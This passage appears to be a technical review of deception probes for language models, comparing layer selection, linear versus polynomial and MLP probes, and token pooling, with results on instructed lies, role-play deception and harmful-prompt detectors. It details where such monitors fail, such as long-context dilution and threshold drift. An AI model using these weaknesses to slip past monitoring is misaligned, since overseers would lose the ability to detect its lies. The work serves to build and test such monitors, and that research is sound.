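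None of the ten layers is near layer 53, two-thirds of the way through the model. The selection rule may be part of the reason. For most of the probes, von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer that reached the highest validation AUROC, so if layers 20 to 50 had tied, they would have chosen layer 20. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a different rule and also selected a fairly shallow layer in Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33, at 41% depth. It ranks layers by their average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness data is tested on others. In every model family it tested, the base model and its chat version had the same best layer, which suggests that chat training does not move the signal much.

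The two-thirds figure therefore describes Boxo and colleagues' experiment but is not a general rule. In Llama 3.3 70B, searching only the second half of the model would have missed all of these layers.

### Peaks among near-perfect scores

Kumar tested the two-thirds claim directly, using four Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The study has three datasets of 2,000 responses each, half labelled honest and half deceptive:

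- answers to factual questions under a system prompt that asks for either an honest answer or a deliberately false one
- role-play in which a character has to deceive someone
- responses in which the model's stated answer contradicts its estimated belief

Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the last token at every layer, splitting the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Kumar also varied the number of components a probe could use, the style of the responses and the kind of deception, but the detailed layer results come from the factual questions.

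The table gives the peak's median location across bootstrap samples, with its 95% interval. The last column shows the layer Kumar used for the main results, after excluding the first 30% of each model's layers because probes there might detect only the system prompt.

| Model | Layers | Median peak depth | 95% interval | Layer used for main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 50.0% | 26.9–96.2% | 8 (30.8% depth) |
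| 4B | 34 | 17.6% | 2.9–94.1% | 33 (97.1%) |
| 12B | 48 | 64.6% | 37.5–97.9% | 23 (47.9%) |
| 27B | 62 | 41.9% | 14.5–98.4% | 27 (43.5%) |

The medians show no pattern with model size, and only the 12B model's median is close to two-thirds. Kumar concludes that the two-thirds rule is "not falsified", because all four intervals overlap the range from 60% to 75% depth. This is true, but the intervals are too wide to be much of a test. All four include every depth from 37.5% to 94.1%, so the data are equally compatible with a one-half or nine-tenths rule.

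The peak's location means little in the 4B model. The median peak is at 17.6% depth, but the best layer is at 97.1% when the first 30% of layers are excluded. In the 1B model, Kumar used the first layer past the cut-off, so a different cut-off could have produced a different "best" layer.

Probes at almost every layer separate honest from deceptive responses nearly perfectly. In all four models, AUROC exceeds 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers and stays above 0.996 past 30% depth. The test set contains about 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses, which make about 40,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe puts about 40 of those pairs in the wrong order, and 0.998 means about 80. A single honest response that scores above every deceptive one puts about 200 pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC by 0.005. That is more than the difference between the best and worst layers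 past 30% depth, so a single response can change which layer has the highest AUROC.

Ties are another problem, because when several layers score exactly 1, common software returns the first. This moves the reported peak towards the input even though the later tied layers perform equally well.

Kumar's factual questions were probably too easy a test to show where the model represents deception. The system prompt contains an explicit instruction to lie or be honest, so a probe only needs to detect a trace of that instruction, which may remain through most of the model's layers. In 29–41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction. The probes did about as well on those responses as on the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model. Boxo and colleagues asked models to argue for a particular answer, so a probe had to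 detect something about whether that answer was right. This may explain why probes on early layers were near chance in their study but nearly perfect in Kumar's.

Flat curves also appear outside research on instructed lies. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three 7B and 8B models reach a plateau of at least 0.998 AUROC on a synthetic benchmark of hallucinations. On such a plateau, "mid-layer" can describe a range of layers that work, but it matters little which layer scores highest.

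### When the curve gives no clear answer

If the curve is flat and high, a sweep can only narrow the choice to a range of layers. To find the range, the researcher can bootstrap the difference between each layer's score and the best layer's, using the same resampled responses for both, and keep the layers whose interval for the difference includes zero. This is more precise than checking whether the layers' separate intervals overlap, because much of the sampling noise affects both layers equally and cancels out.

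A harder validation set may separate the remaining layers, because layers that tie on ordinary data can perform very differently on other data. Kumar's probe on the 27B model averaged an AUROC of 0.485 across eight writing styles at layer 27, but about 0.92 at layer 34 in a later experiment. Kumar attributes the gap to the change of layer. However, the 4B model's average also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to 0.91, with no reported change of layer, so something else may have contributed.

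If the layers still tie, a layer from the middle of the plateau is a sensible default, because the layers on either side of it also work. Taking the earliest layer saves some computation if the monitor can stop running the model there, but it is riskier, since an early layer may score well only because the training and validation sets share a simple cue.

Another option is to use several layers. *HalluTracer* averages the scores of probes at all layers, and this average beat the single layer chosen on the training data in all 18 conditions, by 0.0055 to 0.0515 AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers spread between 30% and 90% depth. If the curve is flat near 0.5, choosing or averaging layers is unlikely to help. A flat curve suggests too little data, wrong labels, the wrong token or a probe that is too simple.

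A curve with two peaks may result from noise, or the probe may be detecting two different signals, such as the instruction to lie at one depth and the falsehood of the statement at another. The bootstrap helps distinguish these cases, but only if the researcher looks at the full distribution of selected layers. If half the resamples select layer 6 and half select layer 33, the median could fall near layer 20, which may not have been selected in any resample.

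If both peaks persist, the next step is to check whether the two probes flag the same responses. Either layer will work if they do. If they don't, responses in which the model ignored its instructions are especially useful for comparing the probes, because a probe that gives a high score to an honest answer after an instruction to lie is probably detecting the instruction. Using both probes may be worthwhile if each catches real lies that the other misses.

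The choice of layer can also depend on the validation set, as von Klinski and colleagues found with two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One is trained on prewritten true statements, each placed after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest. The other uses only the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" Layers 4 and 5 were selected for these probes when the validation data resembled the training data, and layers 22 and 36 when it consisted of role-playing scenarios.

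Von Klinski and colleagues then tested all four combinations on models playing characters who deny known facts, such as a flat-earther. In one test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, each under its own system prompt. In the other test, both answers followed the character's prompt. An AUROC above 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more honest than false ones.

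| Probe | Layer | Separate prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty instructions | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Honesty instructions | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 |

Moving the honesty-instruction probe from layer 4 to layer 22 helped a lot when the system prompts differed, but not when they were the same. This is most likely because layer 22 gave the probe better access to the difference between the prompts. The other probe found a stronger signal at layer 36 than at layer 5, but it ranked the answers the wrong way round when the prompts differed. Choosing a better layer could not fix what either probe had learned from its training data.

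When validation sets favor different layers, the researcher should normally choose the layer that scores best on the set closest to the intended use. If no set is clearly closest, the researcher can choose the layer with the highest average score, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does, or the one with the highest minimum score. Suppose layer 15 scores 0.99 and 0.65 on two sets containing different kinds of lies, while layer 30 scores 0.82 and 0.80. Layer 15 has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.81, but layer 30 is safer for a monitor that may encounter either kind of lie. Every set that influenced the choice of layer counts as validation data, so the final test needs a separate set.

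## Choosing the capacity of a probe at one layer

After choosing a layer, a researcher must choose what kind of function the probe computes from the activation h at that layer. Linear probes all compute a score w·h + b and differ only in the method used to find the weights w. Polynomial and MLP probes can also respond to combinations of features, but have far more parameters to fit.

### Ways to choose a single direction

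The simplest linear probe points from the average honest activation to the average lying one:

w = μ_lie − μ_honest

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced mass-mean probing and recommends it as a simple method that identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. Once the probe direction w is computed, only the threshold has to be fitted. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) sets the threshold by running logistic regression on the one-dimensional scores w·h, where h is the activation vector.

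Full logistic regression fits all the weights at once by minimising

average of −log p(correct label) + λ‖w‖²

The first term rewards the probe for giving high probability to the right labels. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Kumar tries four strengths that span a factor of 1,000 and keeps the one with the best AUROC in cross-validation.

A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is y + n, where y is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest response, and n measures how formal the response is. The second is n. Formality is unrelated to lying and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

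The average lie is at (1, 0) and the average honest response is at (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). A mass-mean probe therefore uses only the first number, which also varies with formality, so it sometimes classifies formal honest responses as lies. Its AUROC is 0.92. Logistic regression can use the weights (1, −1), which give a score of y + n − n = y and an AUROC of 1.

New data can reverse this advantage. If the second number still varies as much but no longer matches the formality in the first, the logistic probe subtracts the wrong amount and its AUROC falls to 0.84. The mass-mean probe doesn't use the second number, so its AUROC stays at 0.92.

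A researcher can make a logistic probe more like a mass-mean probe by increasing the penalty strength λ. As λ grows, the weights shrink and their direction approaches the difference of class means. With a weak penalty, the probe can use any correlation in the training set. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups logistic regression with MLPs, because both maximise the probability of the labels, and puts mass-mean in a separate group with the linear support vector machine, which maximises the gap between the classes.

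Another way to limit a linear probe is to shorten its input. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If q₁ to qₖ are the first k of these directions, the probe computes

v₁(q₁·h) + … + vₖ(qₖ·h) + b

and logistic regression fits only the k weights v and the constant b. This is still a linear probe, with w = v₁q₁ + … + vₖqₖ. It cannot use any signal outside the k chosen directions, and PCA chooses them without looking at the labels.

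### How negation confuses a truth probe

None of these methods protects a probe from training data that is too narrow. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, did not generalize to statements containing "not". The classifier was a small neural network, so having more capacity than a linear probe did not prevent the failure.

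Bürger and colleagues explain it with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·π·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also does so for affirmative statements, but it is reversed for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues find both by least squares, which has an exact solution.

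The activations of true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions. The table shows an example where t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1) and μ is zero.

| Statement | True? | Position | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | yes | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| The sky is green | no | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
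| The sky is not green | yes | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The sky is not blue | no | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements scores along (1, 1). It separates the first two statements but gives the last two the same score. If t_P were twice as long, the probe would learn (1, 2). "The sky is not green" would then score −3 and "The sky is not blue" would score +3, so the probe would rank false negated statements above true ones.

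In this example, adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem even for a mass-mean probe, because the t_P parts cancel and the difference of means becomes 2t_G. The direction that separates all four statements was already present, but it could not be identified from affirmative statements alone because (1, 1) separates those too.

In real models, affirmative and negated statements also need slightly different thresholds. Bürger and colleagues therefore build a two-dimensional probe in four steps:

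1. Find t_G by least squares on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements, and take its direction d.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, t_G·h and d·h.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those two numbers.

The final score is α(t_G·h) + β(d·h) + b, which equals (αt_G + βd)·h + b. So the two-dimensional probe also scores activations along one direction. It has less freedom than ordinary logistic regression because that direction must lie in the plane spanned by t_G and d.

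Bürger and colleagues compared these probes on layer 12 of the 32-layer LLaMA3-8B. They trained the probes on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on role-play lies. In one role-play, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted the model's role-play replies by hand, keeping 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across training runs.

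| Probe | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and polarity | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Difference of class means | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |

Logistic regression did slightly better than the other two on statements that resembled its training data, but clearly worse on the role-plays. It recognised 57% of the clear lies on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points, against 91% for the two-dimensional probe. The main problem was its direction rather than its threshold, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was about 0.86 along the logistic direction and almost 1.00 along t_G. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression finds a worse direction because it fits the direction and the threshold together.

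The role-play comparison shows that a linear probe can have too much freedom as well as too little, but it used only 104 replies from one model. On 18 more ambiguous lies, logistic regression did better than the difference of means (68% against 59%). The result may also depend on the strength of the regularization penalty, since a stronger one would have moved the logistic regression direction towards the difference of means.

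### Polynomial and MLP probes

A linear probe fails when the label depends on how two features combine, as in the earlier example of belief a and assertion b. A probe that can multiply features solves this example, because (a − b)² is 4 for every lie and 0 for every honest response.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build such a probe by adding terms to a linear one. The first extra term is a weighted sum of all products of two numbers in the activation. An activation with 5,120 numbers would need 26.2 million weights for this, and terms with three or more factors would need vastly more. They keep the size down by replacing each term with a sum of powers:

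s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. For each power k, the probe measures the activation along 64 learned directions, raises each result to the power k, and sums them with weights λ. The (a − b)² rule needs only one direction and the power 2.

A probe that multiplies features could also use t_P. A statement's position along t_P reflects τ·π, so multiplying it by the polarity π gives τ, the truth of the statement. Bürger and colleagues say that a nonlinear classifier using both truth directions might be more accurate than theirs, and that the possible gain was large in one of their models, Gemma-7B.

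Oldfield and colleagues train their polynomial one power at a time. They fit an ordinary logistic probe and freeze it, then fit the squared terms to improve on its score, freeze those, and continue up to the fifth power. The polynomial still works as a probe when cut off after any power, so a monitor can compute the higher powers only when the linear part gives a probability close to 0.5. On Gemma 3 27B, this approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt on average than a linear probe.

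An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

Each hidden unit measures the activation along its own direction and outputs zero below some threshold. With enough units, an MLP can approximate any smooth boundary between lies and honest responses. The boundary in the belief example takes two units. The trained weights depend on the random starting point of gradient descent, so Oldfield and colleagues average over five runs. Kumar's MLP has 256 hidden units. Its training uses dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the units at each step, and ends once the validation AUROC stops improving.

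### Parameters and training examples

The table lists probe sizes for a model with 5,120 numbers per activation. The sizes in the first three rows include only the parameters fitted after the directions are fixed.

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 1 |
| Truth and polarity | 3 |
| Logistic regression on 50 principal components | 51 |
| Logistic regression on the whole activation | 5,121 |
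| Polynomial up to squares, 64 directions | 332,865 |
| Polynomial up to fifth powers, 64 directions per power | 1,316,097 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 1,311,233 |

The MLP has 256 × 5,120 weights into its hidden units, 256 constants for those units, 256 output weights and one final constant. It has 256 times as many parameters as the logistic probe. With 3,000 training examples, the MLP has 437 parameters per example and the logistic probe has 1.7.

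A linear probe with 5,121 parameters can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 5,121 examples, unless the activations are affinely dependent. Most lie datasets are smaller than that. Kumar, for example, trains on 1,200 responses. Perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that the activations encode lying, and a linear probe needs a weight penalty and held-out data just as an MLP does.

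Parameter counts overstate the difference in capacity between a linear probe and an MLP, because regularisation penalties, dropout and early stopping all limit how much of its capacity a probe can use. But an MLP can still fit a few thousand examples in many more ways, and there is no way to tell from those examples which of these fits will work on other lies. With a dataset of that size, it makes sense to start with a regularised linear probe and switch to an MLP only if it scores better on data from a different source.

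### How many components detection needs

Kumar measured how much probe capacity the factual-question dataset requires by training logistic probes on the first k principal components of the activations. All scores are AUROCs at the layer used for each model's main results.

| Input to the probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
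| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 components | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 components | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Whole activation, linear | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Whole activation, MLP | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Five components are enough for an AUROC above 0.9 in every model, and fifty come within 0.005 of the full linear probe. The MLP, which Kumar describes as an upper bound, scores slightly below the linear probe in two of the four models. With about 400 test responses, these differences are too small to mean anything. In-distribution detection of these instructed lies therefore needs very little capacity. This may not hold for lying in general, because the probes may only be detecting the instruction to lie.

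The table does not rule out the hypothesis that the model encodes deception along a single direction, although Kumar also concludes that it does so "decisively" because one component gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar defines the hypothesis as the existence of some direction w for which sigmoid(w·h + b) gives the probability of deception. Logistic regression on the whole activation computes exactly this function and reaches an AUROC of at least 0.998.

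The one-component probe fails because PCA ignores the labels. The first component is the direction in which activations vary most, and that variation can come from topic, length or style. In the formality example, a single direction, (1, −1), separates lies from honest responses perfectly. The first principal component is roughly (0.85, 0.53), which mostly measures formality, and its AUROC is 0.81. The second component reaches 0.99, and a probe on both reaches 1. The probe needs both components for perfect separation only because the right direction isn't one of PCA's axes.

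Measurements on real activations support this explanation. After Bürger and colleagues removed the differences between topics and averaged over the statements in each class, two components closely matching t_G and t_P accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance. In the raw activations, the same components accounted for only about 10%. A component can therefore separate true from false statements very well and still account for little of the overall variance.

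Kumar also gives a second argument that the signal is distributed. For each question, Kumar subtracts the honest activation from the deceptive one, then applies PCA to these differences. To estimate how much variance the components would have by chance, Kumar flips the sign of each difference at random and repeats this 1,000 times. No real component exceeds the chance level in any case, and Kumar takes this as a sign that the probes combine many weak features.

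However, this test could hardly have found a shared direction. If every lie shifts the activation the same way, that shift is the average of the differences, which PCA normally subtracts first. Random sign flips bring the average close to zero, so the shift stays in the comparison data and increases its variance. A strong shared direction therefore leaves the real data with less variance than the comparison data. Skipping the subtraction would not help, because flipping signs would then leave the components unchanged. None of Kumar's ratios of real to chance variance is above 1, which fits this explanation.

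The better evidence against one universal direction is that Kumar's probes for one kind of deception often fail on another. Each kind could still have its own direction.

### Removing one direction at a time

Another way to count directions is to remove them. Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to strip protected attributes from representations, repeats three steps:

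1. Train a linear probe and take its direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and continue until the accuracy falls to chance.

The second step replaces h with h − w(w·h)/‖w‖², which sets the activation's component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which compares most of these probe families at two depths, expresses the activation after k rounds as the original multiplied by k such projections.

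Boxo and colleagues applied the method to their probes for arguments in favour of wrong answers. They report about 20 directions related to deception in the 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14B Qwen and the 7B DeepSeek model. They suspect that more capable models will have more relevant directions.

These counts show that no single removal erases the signal, which matters to anyone trying to delete a deception feature by removing a probe's direction. But the counts do not measure the number of features. In the formality example, lying changes only the first number of the activation. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Removing it leaves (1, 1), along which the score is y + 2n. This score still predicts lying with an AUROC of 0.76, so the method finds two directions for one feature. The second direction predicts lying only because formality affects both numbers. Real activations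 contain thousands of correlated numbers, so the same overcounting could happen there.

Sampling error adds rounds. If limited data gives a probe direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.8, removing it leaves 60% of the true direction's length for the next probe to find. The larger models in Boxo and colleagues' study may also have taken more rounds because their probes started further above chance.

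The count also depends on how each round chooses its direction. If the researcher removes the difference of class means instead of the logistic direction, one round always gives the two classes the same average activation in the training set, however many features the model has. The best logistic regression then gives every response the same probability, as in the belief example. Some signal may remain in held-out data, because the estimated means are not exact.

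Some of the removable directions probably correspond to separate features, though not necessarily to features of truth or deception. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, a new linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The new direction failed on other topics, even when the training data included both affirmative and negated statements. They conclude that the model has features that each correlate with truth within a single topic. When they added statements joined by "and" to the training data, the new direction worked on compound statements about other topics, so some general signal also remained outside t_G and t_P.

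Researchers can learn more by testing each removed direction on a dataset not used in training than by counting rounds of removal. If a later direction works only on the original dataset, it probably reflects that dataset's topics or wording. If it also works on the new dataset, it may still reflect information correlated with the first direction, so it helps to check whether the two probes make the same mistakes.

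### What extra capacity gained on a large dataset

Kumar's dataset left an MLP almost no room to improve on a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues used far more data and a harder task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in WildGuardMix. This dataset has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples, many of them written to deceive a classifier. The table shows F1 scores on the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of prompts flagged as harmful that really are. The polynomial probe has terms up to the fifth degree, and the MLP has about as many parameters as the polynomial probe.

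| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the MLP by less than a point on all four models, and it beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Llama, a simpler probe with only products of two numbers scored 84.78, higher than the full polynomial. These scores are averages, and the gains were larger for some kinds of prompt. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes.

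A validation set drawn from the training data can exaggerate the benefit of a higher-capacity probe. On Qwen, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on the validation set but by only 0.04 on the test set.

In other tests, the extra capacity helped on new data. Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes to ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with a different standard for what counts as harmful. The polynomial probe wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and had higher recall (82.2% against 78.7%). A flexible probe can therefore transfer as well as a simple one or better, at least when it has tens of thousands of varied training examples.

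It is uncertain how far this applies to lies, partly because harmfulness is a property of the prompt. Few researchers have close to 86,800 labelled lies, and Oldfield and colleagues did not test their probes on small datasets, where they expect polynomials and MLPs to need stronger regularisation.

Their layer sweep on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, suggests something to try before adding capacity. The scores are again F1 on the test set.

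| Layer | Depth | Linear | Polynomial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29% | 84.47 | 84.42 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 36% | 84.49 | 84.77 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 43% | 84.62 | 84.78 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 57% | 83.18 | 84.48 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 71% | 82.79 | 83.83 | 1.04 |

The main comparison used only layers 16 and 20 for this model, where the polynomial probe scores more than a point higher than the linear probe. At layer 12, where both probes have their best validation scores, the difference is 0.16 points. Moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 improves its score by 1.44 points, more than replacing it with a polynomial probe at layer 16, and it still has only one weight for each number in the activation.

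## Reading several layers and tokens at once

A probe can read activations from several layers and tokens at once and learn during training which of them matter. Researchers who build such probes usually widen the input span, which is the set of layers and tokens the probe reads, and raise the probe's capacity at the same time. If the new probe does better, either change could be the reason.

The effects of reading more layers and of increasing probe capacity are hard to separate, even in simple cases. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters on one layer and 24,577 on six layers joined together. The six-layer probe is still linear, but it can fit many more labellings of the same examples.

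### Averaging layers or joining them

The simplest way to use several layers is to train one probe per layer and average the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this with linear probes and with MLP probes at six layers, all reading the last token of a reply to a follow-up question:

score = average over layers of [sigmoid(sₗ for the lying reply) − sigmoid(sₗ for the truthful reply)]

Here sₗ is the score from the probe at layer l. The ensemble includes a layer only if its probe's training loss is below 0.6. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so this rule drops only layers whose probes have learned almost nothing. All six layers passed in every final ensemble. The rule comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who used probes to detect reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task.

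Averaging probe outputs across layers helps when the probes make different mistakes. Suppose six probes, each on a different layer, output +1 for a lie or −1 for an honest response, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each probe alone has an AUROC of 0.92. If the noise is independent across layers, the average has an AUROC above 0.999. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between layers, which is more realistic for a residual stream, the average has an AUROC of only 0.93.

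The alternative is to join the activations into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it:

s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w₆·h₆ + b

A joint linear probe can reproduce the average of six linear probes' raw scores, because that average is also a linear function of the six layers' activations. It can also subtract one layer from another. Suppose layer 20 holds a number n that measures the formality of the text, and the next twenty layers add y, which is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest response, along the same direction. Layer 40 then holds n + y. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probe at layer 40 has an AUROC of 0.92 and the probe at layer 20 performs at chance. Averaging their scores does not improve on layer 40 alone, but a joint probe can compute (n + y) − n = y and separate lies from honest responses perfectly. In a residual stream, the difference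 between two layers is exactly what the layers in between have written, and a single-layer probe cannot isolate it.

The best evidence for combining layers comes from a detector of harmful content, not lies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the combined activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information out of a model. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes on smaller sets of layers all did worse.

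That result favours giving a linear probe a wide span of layers, but part of the gain could come from the extra weights, since each layer adds thousands. Cunningham and colleagues also had plenty of training data; they used about a quarter of it and found that more did not help. With only 1,200 labelled responses, a probe that reads many layers of a large model would have hundreds of thousands of weights to fit, and overfitting could easily hurt it more than the extra layers help.

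An all-layer linear probe takes very little computation. It does two operations for each number it reads, so for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, it needs about 670,000 operations per token. (Cunningham and colleagues give 377,000 because they assume 46 layers of 4,096 numbers.) Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion operations per token.

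### Pooling tokens

A probe that reads many tokens has to turn them into one score. Since a plain mean can hide a short lie in a long text, an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If yₜ is the activation of token t, possibly after a small MLP, one attention head computes

s = Σₜ aₜ(v·yₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·yₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

The vector q decides which tokens count and v decides what they count for. A probe can add up several such heads.

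The weights aₜ always sum to 1, so attention can still dilute a signal when there are many tokens. Suppose one token has q·y = 8 and all the others have 0. Among 500 tokens, that token gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 499), or about 86%, of the weight. Among 900,000 tokens, it gets about 0.3%.

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a 500-token text triggers an alarm 0.5% of the time and a 900,000-token text almost always does. A compromise is to average scores over short windows and take the highest average, so that an alarm requires several suspicious tokens close together.

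*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares these methods on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, so it also doesn't test lie detection. All the probes read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. All but the last probe in the table were trained only on short prompts, and the long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe and pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
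|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum per head in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the moving-average probe is a linear probe trained with mean pooling but pooled differently at test time. Misses fell from nearly all attacks to fewer than one in fifty, without a new layer or a more complex function of each activation. The attention probe has far more capacity than the linear probe, yet it missed almost as many long attacks as the mean-pooled probe did.

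Some of these differences have to do with the threshold, which the researchers set on short prompts. The maximum probe score rises with prompt length for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length might make some of the probes with many false alarms usable.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as many computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe performed nearly as well without those extra resources.

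Pooling seems to matter less on texts of ordinary length. The same researchers tested attention probes on Gemma-2 9B with public classification datasets. On TruthfulQA, the dataset most closely related to honesty, the attention probe's median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.93 for logistic regression. But the gap was much larger on a dataset of moral judgements, at 0.94 against 0.83.

The experiment also shows how easily a linear baseline can be made too weak. A linear probe trained with the settings used for the larger probes scored only 0.79 on TruthfulQA, which the researchers attribute to those settings. The linear probes in the Gemini comparison may have been weakened in the same way, although poor training would not explain the difference between the first two rows.

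### Training token scores from one label

A second problem with long responses arises during training. The label usually applies to the whole response, but a monitor that runs while the model is writing needs a score at every token. If two responses begin with the same honest paragraph and only one goes on to lie, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is a lie.

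Cunningham and colleagues encountered this problem with harmful content and made two changes. They average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm. They also weight each token's loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as one with a score of −4. Scoring the shared beginning as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Each change lowered the rate of successful attacks, and the two together lowered it most.

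The same method should work for lies in long answers, though a lie may span fewer than 16 tokens. A false date or a single "no" may take up only two or three.

### The FIBS training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the largest comparison of these designs for detecting lies. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format, with at most 8,000 transcripts in each. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers balanced length and number of messages so that a probe could not rely on them. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

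About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets plus a follow-up question. One family starts with a truthful or deceptive answer, asks "Did you answer accurately?" and supplies either "Yes" or "No". The label concerns this last reply, which gives four cases:

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | honest | lie |
| Deceptive | lie | honest |

Neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label on its own. The same was true of belief and assertion in the earlier example, and this may be one reason MLP probes fit this dataset better. On held-out FIBS transcripts, with activations from the largest Qwen3.5 model, probes on a single layer had an average AUROC of 0.925 for linear probes and 0.956 for MLPs.

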